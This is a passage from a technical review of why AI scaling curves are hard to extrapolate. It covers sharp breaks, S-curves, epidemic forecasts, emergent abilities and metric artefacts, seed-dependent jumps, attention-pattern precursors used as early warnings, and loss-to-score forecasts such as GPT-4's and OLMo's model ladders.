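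The experiments support this account over the alternative that the network finds a solution by random search. With random search, some networks would have solved the task near the start of training, but none did in a million trials. The time to a solution also depended mainly on the network's initial weights and much less on which examples it was trained on. The plateau is avoidable, since error fell from the beginning in two of the network designs, which used an activation function matched to the problem.

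A researcher who tracked the right internal quantity could therefore have predicted a break that the loss curve did not show. This qualifies the limits that Caballero and colleagues found, which apply to extrapolation from the results alone. But Barak and colleagues knew what to track because they had chosen the task's solution themselves and had a mathematical theory of the task. Their training times were also hard to extrapolate. On small problems, the number of steps needed rose as a power of n, but the exponent was higher at larger n, so a forecast based on the small problems would have been too low.

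### How much warning a break gives

The BNSL formula shows why sharpness matters so much. A break at scale d changes the natural logarithm of y by

−c f ln[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]

where y is the result above the floor, c is the change in exponent and f is the width of the break. The term is present at every scale, so a break has some effect before the curve reaches it. The table shows how far the break has already lowered y at different scales if c = 2. These figures are not from Caballero and colleagues, but they follow directly from the formula.

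| Scale | f = 1 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 17% | 1.0% | 0.000000002% |
| 0.5d | 56% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 0.8d | 69% | 39% | 2.0% |
| d | 75% | 50% | 13% |
| 2d | 89% | 80% | 75% |

Halfway to the break, the gentlest of the three has lowered y by more than half, while the sharpest has lowered it by one part in 5,000. By 2d, their effects are similar. Ordinary variation between runs would hide the sharpest break until the data had almost reached it.

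More seeds help very little. If single runs scatter by 1 per cent, the effect of the break with f = 0.1 equals the scatter at about 0.74d. Averaging over N seeds divides the scatter by the square root of N, but divides that scale by only N^(f/2). With 1,000 seeds at every scale, the effect equals the remaining scatter at 0.52d, and with a million seeds at 0.37d.

Even a visible early effect doesn't show how large the break will be. Well below d, the break changes ln y by about −c f (x/d)^(1/f), so a smaller break that comes slightly sooner can have almost the same early effect as a larger one that comes later. For example, with f = 0.1, a break with c = 2 at x = 1,000 and a break with c = 0.5 at x = 871 produce curves that differ by no more than about one part in a million up to x = 500. The curves differ by about 0.25 per cent at x = 800 and by a factor of about 30 at x = 10,000. Estimating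 the size of the break therefore requires runs close to it or beyond it.

### Whether unlimited seeds would help

The claim that the limit holds "even if one has infinitely many seeds" is mathematically too strong. Infinitely many seeds would make the average at each dataset size exact. A BNSL with one break has six constants, and exact averages at a modest number of sizes would generally determine all six, even if every size were well below the break.

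The noiseless simulation should therefore have worked with points far below 415 examples. It didn't, and the cause must be either limited precision or the fitting procedure. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which is enough to distinguish the curves for the two breaks just compared from about x = 170 onwards, if the other constants are known. The data therefore contain the information long before the break, but the fitting procedure can miss it. Caballero and colleagues try a grid of starting values and improve the best of them by least squares. When all the data lie below a sharp break, changing its position, size or width hardly alters the misfit, so the software can easily stop at a wrong answer that fits nearly perfectly.

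Better software and more digits of precision might therefore lower the threshold of 415 in the simulation, but they would make almost no difference to real training results, which are never that precise. Suppose single runs scatter by 10 per cent and a researcher wants the error of the average to be half the effect of the break with c = 2 and f = 0.1. The researcher would need about a million runs at half the scale of the break, and about 10^20 at a tenth of it.

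For a real task, nobody knows how many breaks the curve has. The argument from exact results assumed one break, which was known in the simulation because the researchers had generated the data from their own formula. Exact values over a whole interval would still determine the curve, because it is analytic, but dataset sizes are whole numbers, and there are only 272 of them from 144 to 415. With enough breaks, BNSL curves can match the averages at all 272 sizes to any stated precision and still differ completely at 10,000 examples.

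The need for data that reach a known break thus comes mostly from limits in precision and fitting, and a better method could in principle reduce it. No method that uses only the curve can predict a further break at an unknown scale, however many seeds it has. The word "currently" in the conclusion about further breaks is too cautious if it refers to curve fitting, but reasonable if it allows for other evidence, such as the internal measurements in the parity experiments.

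### Sharp breaks and the analytic bound

The theorem on analytic functions from the previous section requires that the ellipse around the data exclude a break's two complex points, ln x = ln d ± iπf. The width of the break therefore limits how far beyond the data the bound can apply. The calculations below apply the theorem to BNSL and come from neither paper.

Suppose the data cover four orders of magnitude and a break is centred one order of magnitude beyond the largest run. The largest permitted ellipse extends beyond the data by 1.44 orders of magnitude for f = 1, 1.13 for f = 0.5, and 1.006 for f = 0.1, where it ends almost exactly at the break. The bound becomes useless before the tip of the ellipse, so it gives no information about what follows a sharp break, however accurate the measurements are.

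A sharp break inside the data does even more damage. If a break with f = 0.1 lies in the middle of the same four orders of magnitude, the ellipse ends at a scale only 1 per cent above the largest run. If the researcher discards everything except the last order of magnitude, the ellipse around the remaining runs extends an order of magnitude beyond them. This agrees with the finding that runs from before a sharp break are often useless, and including them can make a method that relies on smoothness perform worse.

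### S-curves

An S-curve is hard to extrapolate for a different reason. Its bend is gradual, but early data leave the ceiling and the turning point almost undetermined. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the turning point, at which y is half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is close to an exponential, K e^(−rt₀) e^(rt). Doubling the ceiling and delaying the turning point by one doubling time leaves this exponential unchanged.

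| Time | Ceiling 1,000, turning point 10 | Ceiling 2,000, turning point 11 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 111 | 118 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 500 | 667 | 33% |
| 20 | 999 | 1,996 | 100% |

A quantity y that follows a logistic curve grows at a relative rate of r(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling and r is the rate when y is close to zero. When y has reached 3 per cent of the ceiling, the relative rate is 3 per cent below r, and this slowdown is the only evidence of the ceiling in the data. A forecaster who can measure the rate only to within 5 per cent can't yet tell whether there is a ceiling.

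If t is the logarithm of scale, a logistic curve is also a BNSL with one break, because it rises as a power law and then levels off. A steeper rise makes the break sharper. The same difficulty therefore arises for test scores plotted against compute and for S-curves that forecasters fit to AI progress over time.

Epidemics provide real examples because the total number of cases often follows an S-curve. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits the Richards model, an S-curve with an adjustable bend, to the 2003 outbreak of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in the Toronto area. The second wave's turning point was 24 May. The table shows the fitted final number of cases as more data became available.

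| Data up to | Fitted final number of cases | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244–261 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

The data up to 25 May already included the turning point, but the range from that fit just missed the value that the estimates later settled on. Four days later, the estimate was too high. The study could identify this turning point only a week after it happened, and two others in the same outbreak only after 10 and 5 days.

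### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, studied the same problem during the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. Their model divides the population into people who are susceptible, confined at home, infected, and recovered or dead. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. Infected people transmit the virus at a rate β and recover or die at a combined rate λ. As long as only a small share of the population has been infected, the number currently infected grows at the rate

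β [p + q e^(−(p+q)t)] / (p + q) − λ

where t is the time since confinement began. Growth starts at β − λ and slows towards βp/(p + q) − λ. If that final rate is negative, infections peak and decline. If it is positive, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially at a slower pace, until it runs out of susceptible people. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend is no proof that a peak is coming.

A small change in one constant can determine which of the two outcomes occurs. The study's preprint, *Predictability* (2020), gives typical fitted values of β = 0.425, q = 0.062, λ = 0.021 and p = 0.007 per day. The next table keeps the first three fixed and varies p, using Castro and colleagues' formula, but the calculation is not theirs.

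| p per day | Peak | Infections on day 18, compared with p = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | day 62 | 1.5% lower |
| 0.003 | day 87 | – |
| 0.007 | none | 6.0% higher |

Two epidemics that differ by 1.5 per cent in the number infected after 18 days of confinement can peak 25 days apart. In a third, with 6 per cent more infections than the slower of the two, confinement produces no peak. Daily case counts are rarely accurate enough to tell the three epidemics apart.

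Castro and colleagues fitted the model to official Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities closed. The model fitted those data well, but gave only a 26 per cent probability that confinement would produce a peak. Infections did peak, around 18 April. This doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. An event with a probability of 26 per cent happens about one time in four, and the forecast assumed unchanged conditions, but the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

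The end of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. A fit to the data up to the peak began to miss the actual numbers after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, predictions of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October. Adding data did not always narrow the forecasts.

Castro and colleagues argue that the uncertainty does not come from bad data, since it persists with error-free artificial data. They generated an epidemic that confinement would not control and fitted the model to its growing phase. The forecasts varied widely, and 3 per cent of them wrongly showed an epidemic under control. This claim needs the same qualification as the one about infinitely many seeds, because exact data from a known formula would determine its constants. The forecasts still varied partly because the fitting method treats the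 scatter in the data as unknown. With the prior listed in the preprint, it would estimate a scatter of about 2.6 per cent even from 30 perfect daily values. An error of that size is enough to move the peak by weeks, as the table above shows. Real case counts scatter at least that much, so the practical conclusion holds for them.

The choice of formula also matters. Castro and colleagues compare their model, which includes confinement, with the logistic curve and the similar Gompertz curve, both of which fit single outbreaks well. Those two curves always level off, so a forecaster who fits one to a slowing epidemic will predict a peak whatever the data are. The confinement model also allows growth to slow and then continue, which makes its forecasts much less certain.

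## Sudden jumps in test scores, metrics and random seeds

The sharp breaks in the previous section appear in curves averaged over many training runs. Charts of large language models usually show a single run at each scale, and often a test score instead of a loss. A jump on such a chart may come from an abrupt change in the model, a scoring rule that makes gradual change look abrupt, or chance differences between runs.

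### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Its charts show scores close to random guessing up to some scale and well above it afterwards. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at about 10^23. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 2.5 × 10^24 operations without the design changes they had suggested.

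Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. This is true when those scores stay at chance, because extrapolating a flat line gives only more chance scores. The ability may still be predictable, since another measurement of the same models may have been improving all along. Wei and colleagues themselves found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores still looked random. They also warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training data can lower it.

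In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to calling sudden jumps in test scores "emergence". In other sciences, the word means that a system can now be described in a new and simpler way, and the change need not be abrupt. Their point about terminology is fair, but it doesn't change the forecasting problem.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For five tokens this gives:

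| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

For five-token answers, raising the accuracy per token from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 3 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 56. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls by 2 each time.

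Small tests exaggerate sudden jumps in scores. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.25 gets about one five-token answer in 1,000 fully right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. Multiple-choice scoring has an even sharper threshold, because a model gets full credit as soon as it gives the correct option the highest probability, even by a tiny margin.

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token corrections needed, the jumps became smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model was above chance on the original all-or-nothing score. The team also produced jumps on purpose by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only when the error fell below a cutoff, although the error itself declined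 smoothly.

On BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the metrics cause the jumps. If most BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause.

If the argument is right, a forecaster should do better by extrapolating the negative logarithm of the score than the score itself. Krakauer and colleagues cite scores on three-digit addition of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts about 32 per cent for the largest model. Under the assumptions of Schaeffer and colleagues, the negative logarithm of the score is the answer's length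 in tokens times the loss per token, so it follows a power law if the loss does. It is 4.61 for the smallest model and 2.53 for the next. A power law through those two values gives 0.34 at 175 billion parameters, which corresponds to a score of 72 per cent.

This calculation comes from neither paper, and it depends heavily on the smallest model's score. A score of 2 per cent would give a prediction of 56 per cent, and a score of 0.5 per cent would give 81 per cent. Telling these scores apart reliably takes well over a thousand test questions.

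The assumption of independent errors is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede. With a per-token accuracy of 0.9, the share of fully correct five-token answers could range from 50 per cent, if no answer contains more than one error, to 90 per cent, if every wrong answer has all five tokens wrong. To convert one score into the other, a forecaster needs to know how errors cluster and whether the clustering changes with scale.

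### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some thresholds remain even with a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were the exam collections MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2.

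For the two exam collections, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous measures, and the threshold stayed where it was. The measures were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so a lower score is better.

The Brier score can improve before a model has learned anything about the questions. On a four-option test whose correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 per cent gets 0.75, also without using the question. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability, and the models reached such scores only after the threshold.

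Schaeffer and colleagues reported that LaMDA's jumps on four tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published values were divided by the number of options, though this is a conjecture based on the published chart. If so, only the largest model beat guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models was uninformative.

The loss on the correct answer can mislead in a similar way, because a model may come to give every option a higher probability. If the probabilities of the right and wrong answers all double, the loss on the right one falls but the model's choice stays the same. A smooth curve under a continuous metric therefore doesn't prove that the ability grew smoothly.

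Once loss falls below the threshold that Du and colleagues found, scores climb gradually from the level of guessing. Their result contradicts the claim that a continuous metric always removes the threshold, but it does not show an ability appearing all at once. The threshold value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer.

Other evidence for real thresholds comes from smaller or more artificial cases. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length, shift abruptly at the same point in training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. That threshold is a limit on what the network can compute, so changing the metric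 wouldn't remove it. But the largest models already have many layers, so a lack of depth may not explain the jumps reported for them.

A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. A researcher who finds a new jump can at least check whether it still appears with other metrics, with other prompts, and when the questions are split by difficulty. Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even when each group improves more smoothly.

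A jump that comes entirely from the metric may still matter to a user, because a program with one wrong token may not run. For an answer of 100 tokens, raising the accuracy per token from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of a fully correct answer from 0.003 per cent to 37 per cent, enough to make a useless model useful. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want. The metric argument is thus mostly advice to extrapolate a quantity that changes smoothly and then work out what it implies for the score that matters.

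### Runs that split into two groups

Changing the metric does not remove a jump that comes from differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two separate groups, depending on whether the run had learned a general method. As models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score stayed low and then jumped.

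Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is continuous but still sensitive to a single error. The two groups remained, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split.

One change was abrupt even across the whole population of runs. With the network's width fixed, no run with fewer than three layers succeeded, but a group of runs with three layers did. Because most three-layer runs still failed, a researcher who did only one run at each size would probably overestimate the minimum size needed for the task.

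An average score can also be misleading when the share of successful runs changes. On a counting task, the average fell and then recovered as networks became wider. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, and the average among successful runs rose throughout.

Average scores can change smoothly even when the scores of single runs are erratic. Suppose, for example, that every successful run scores 90 per cent, every failed run scores 2 per cent, and the chance of success rises over five model sizes.

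| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% or 90% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 2% or 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 2% or 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 2% or 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 2% or 90% |

A researcher who trained 1,000 seeds at the third size would know the average score to within about 1.4 points. A developer who trains one model of that size will get a score 44 points above or below that average, depending on whether the run succeeds. An 80 per cent prediction interval for that run has to include both 2 and 90, so a forecaster would do better to state the two possible scores and the chance of each.

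If a developer trains one model at each of the five sizes, there is a 72 per cent chance that the scores show a single clean jump, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes. The chart would then appear to show a threshold in model size, even though the chance of success has no such threshold.

Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset the weights in its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did 80 runs for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, nearly all the runs scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, the runs split into two groups, and above 20 per cent, all of them scored at least roughly as well as guessing. A model three times as large reached that level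 in every run with 10 per cent MMLU questions.

The runs still split into groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on MMLU, but the distribution of loss on the training text across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak. Training loss alone is therefore a poor predictor of which group a run will fall into.

This experiment is weaker evidence about large models than the addition task is about small ones. A score near zero is far below guessing and means the model failed to give a valid answer letter, so the main split in scores reflected answer format more than knowledge of the subjects. The 80 runs also shared nearly all of their starting weights, so the experiment measures how reliably a model relearns something rather than how much independent training runs differ.

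### Sparse attention patterns

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained separately from the start. It uses Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9.

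Depending on the seed, some of the smaller models never learned this. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it, though at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose steeply between two checkpoints. Even if all ten seeds succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

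Baherwani and colleagues trace the sudden rise to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each token draws on each earlier one. To continue the repeated sequence, one head has to link each number to the number before it, and another has to find where the current number occurred earlier and copy what followed. Both heads spread their attention almost evenly before the jump, and after it each had the attention pattern needed for its step.

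To test whether the patterns caused the jump, they copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the patterns were what the earlier model lacked. The effect may be somewhat overstated, because they chose the 16 heads by how much each one raised the probability of that same answer.

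They then built a task with a known correct pattern. Each of 16 output bits depends on 3 of 16 input bits, much as in the parity task of the previous section. The loss fell in steps, and the step they examined came when two heads learned which inputs one of the outputs needed. When they biased the heads towards the correct pattern from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. The slow part of learning was therefore the search for the few relevant inputs. With 32 inputs and patterns of medium sparsity, models made no progress.

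These results suggest another way a jump could appear when scores are plotted against model size. The Pythia runs stop at step 143,000. As a hypothetical example, if an ability typically formed at step 200,000 in one model and at step 100,000 in a larger one, only the larger model would usually have it when training ended. The size at which the ability seems to emerge would then depend on how long the developer trained the models, and longer training would lower it.

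### Warning signs during training

If an ability depends on an internal pattern, part of that pattern may form early enough to give a warning. Barak and colleagues found such hidden progress on the parity task. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tests whether hidden progress can support a forecast with a stated lead time and false-alarm rate.

The ability is induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed the first time. Its known precursor is the first of the two heads just described, which links each token to the one before it. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with identical settings but different random seeds. The alarm went off when the precursor's score passed a fixed level.

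The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as the ability appeared across runs, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the training steps before the ability appeared. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change already under way.

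Howe used half the runs to set prediction intervals 300 steps wide, and these contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. This is a modest improvement over a simpler forecast. Every run acquired induction within the same 1,750-step window, so someone who had seen a few runs could have roughly predicted when a new one would do so before it began. The precursor narrowed that range to 300 steps, but only after most of the steps before the event had passed.

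The rule was then tested on ten runs with a wider network and ten with a different artificial language, and it predicted 19 of the 20 correctly. It failed when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had almost the same effect. Across 80 runs, the time to the alarm was a fairly constant fraction of the time to the ability, with a median of 84 per cent. Howe therefore replaced the fixed lead with a ratio, so that an alarm at step 5,000 now predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The new rule was right for all five runs in a further test.

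To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the original language, the alarm did not go off for any of these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without induction. In that language, the precursor formed whether or not the model could learn induction, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time as the precursor removed all ten false alarms.

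For practical use, the failure matters more than the high correlation. A circuit that serves one purpose in a small artificial language may serve many in a model trained on ordinary text, and nobody could rely on an alarm without testing it on models that lack the ability. Such tests need many runs. Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs with the appropriate version of the alarm, but if the runs are comparable, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 9 per cent.

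Howe, the preprint's sole author, ran all of these tests. Howe recorded the predictions before each experiment, but in the project's own code repository rather than with an outside body. Howe also reports failures, including an alarm in an earlier experiment that seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but then failed its confirmation test.

Baherwani and colleagues independently support part of the account. They also found that the timing of an ability varies with the seed and coincides with new attention patterns, but they did not test whether one pattern could be used to predict the rest. Howe checked published checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo, another family of open models, and found the precursor before the ability in both. In the Pythia models, the precursor was already well above the alarm level at about 1.07 billion tokens, when the models still could not copy. They could copy by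 the next checkpoint Howe examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens. These checkpoints confirm the order of events, but they are too far apart to date the precursor or the ability precisely enough to test the lead time. An independent replication would need new runs with more frequent checkpoints.

Even a reliable alarm of this kind could not forecast an ability before training, as a scaling curve is meant to, because there is no precursor to measure until the run starts. If an ability forms on day 60 of a training run, the alarm goes off around day 51. A developer could use those nine days to prepare tests or pause the run, but would already have chosen the model's size and used most of the compute needed to reach the ability. The alarm also works only for abilities that someone has named in advance and that have a known precursor, and Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known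 precursor.

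## Predicting task performance from training loss

When a test score jumps while loss falls smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate the loss and then convert it into a score. This two-step forecast needs one fitted curve that gives loss as a function of scale and another, called the link here, that gives the score as a function of loss.

### From scale to loss to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, made such forecasts for eight multiple-choice tests. Their first step predicts the task loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They use the Chinchilla formula for this, with separate constants for each test. The second step uses an S-shaped link:

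score = b − a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the task loss, b is the score a model approaches at very low loss, and b − a is the score of a model that guesses. The curve is steepest at L₀, and k sets how steep it is. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings, the fitted constants are a = 0.73, b = 0.99, k = 12.74 and L₀ = 0.77. The table uses these constants to show how the predicted score changes if the loss forecast is too high by 0.02, an error of 2 to 4 per cent.

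| True task loss | Score at that loss | Score if the forecast is 0.02 too high | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 27.1% | 26.8% | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 37.7% | 35.4% | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 57.9% | 4.6 |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | 89.6% | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 96.7% | 96.1% | 0.6 |

The same error in loss causes about 20 times as much error in the predicted score in the middle of the curve as at the top of the table. On the flat parts, almost any loss forecast gives an accurate score prediction. But scores from a flat part are little help in working out how score depends on loss, so a forecaster whose models all had losses above 1.10 could not tell where the steep part begins.

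An equal change in loss affects some task scores much more than others. According to the fitted curves, a rise in loss from 0.65 to 0.75 lowers the HellaSwag score by 19 points, while a rise from 0.75 to 0.85 lowers the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by only 4 points.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict scores directly from model size and the amount of training data with a single formula, but the average error exceeded 30 points. One advantage of the two-step method is that the link between loss and score can be fitted to checkpoints from the middle of training. The team had about 1,400 of these checkpoints but only 16 finished small models.

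### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known successful forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on its internal code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without partial results from that run, and the report describes the prediction as highly accurate.

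OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. This forecast skipped the loss step. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and OpenAI assumed that its average negative logarithm follows a power law in compute C:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval before training ended, using only information available before training began. That makes them stronger evidence than a fit published afterwards, but they don't cover all of HumanEval. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models found them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but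 GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

The method also works only if every model in the fit has solved every problem at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that all the smaller ones fail.

Even a correct forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate doesn't determine the average pass rate. If a model solves each of two problems 30 per cent of the time, its average pass rate is 30 per cent. If it solves one 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, its average pass rate is 50 per cent, but the average logarithm is the same.

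### Scores that fall before they rise

OpenAI gives an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model is given the odds and outcome of a bet and must judge whether someone was right to take it. Paying $10 for a 90 per cent chance of $100 is a good decision even if the bet loses. Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, which is called inverse scaling, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Researchers call such a fall and recovery U-shaped scaling.

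Scores can follow a U-shape as models grow if the models learn a misleading rule, such as "a good outcome means a good decision", before they learn the real task. Suppose a test has two options per question and a model properly solves a share s of the questions. On each of the rest, it follows the misleading rule with probability m and gets the answer wrong, and otherwise it guesses. Its score is s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2. A small model with s = 0 and m = 0 scores 50 per cent, a medium one with s = 0.1 and m = 0.6 scores 28 per cent, and a large one with s = 0.9 and m = 0.9 scores about 91 per cent.

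Loss on ordinary text could fall steadily across all three models. An S-shaped curve relating loss to task scores can't describe these scores, because such a curve either only rises or only falls. Someone with only the small and medium models would probably forecast a further decline in scores.

### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on four amounts of data. They used the ladder to predict the task performance of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models took about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder. The whole ladder took about 1 per cent of the compute used for the two models.

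The next table gives the size of each error. The actual scores are approximate, calculated from the published absolute and relative errors.

| Test | Actual score, 7B model | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| PIQA | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 82% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 60% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 49% | 5.2 | 3.8 |
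| ARC-Easy | 85% | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 62% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

Four forecasts were accurate enough to be useful for planning. The worst were for ARC, a set of school science questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the method predicted about 51 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 77 per cent on ARC-Easy, well below the actual scores. Using the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model gave larger errors overall, although the errors on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

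Bhagia and colleagues tested their predictions on held-out models. OpenAI registered its predictions before its large runs, but Bhagia and colleagues do not claim to have done so. The forecasts in *Predict before you train* also came before the runs, but they covered only loss.

On ARC-Easy, the fitted floor was too high. The fitted constants gave a task loss of about 0.61 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13.3 per cent above the actual loss. The actual loss was therefore about 0.53, below the floor of 0.56, so no increase in model size or data could have brought the forecast down to it. This is an example of the unreliable floors discussed in the section on estimation error, and it made the score forecasts too pessimistic.

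When Bhagia and colleagues replaced task loss with loss on general web text, the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.9 to 1.4 per cent on ARC-Challenge and from 9.4 to 1.2 per cent on ARC-Easy. Web-text loss predicted less accurately than task loss on MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. A forecaster would have to choose between the two before knowing which worked better on each test.

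All these scores come from a format that suits small models. The model is given only the question, and its answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. In the more common format, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, the model is given all the options and picks a letter. Small models score no better than chance in this format. The two large models' accuracy rose rapidly after about 70,000 training steps for one and 20,000 for the other. For each model, the rise came at nearly the same step on every test.

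The ladder contained no information about this rise, so to forecast MMLU scores in the letter format, Bhagia and colleagues had to fit the link to checkpoints of the target models taken after it. Their forecasts of how the ability would improve once it had appeared were within 0.4 points, but they needed data from the first half of one large run and the first quarter of the other.

### How often a simple link works

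Some researchers use a simpler link, in which the score is a straight-line function of a transformed loss:

score = a·e^(cL) + b

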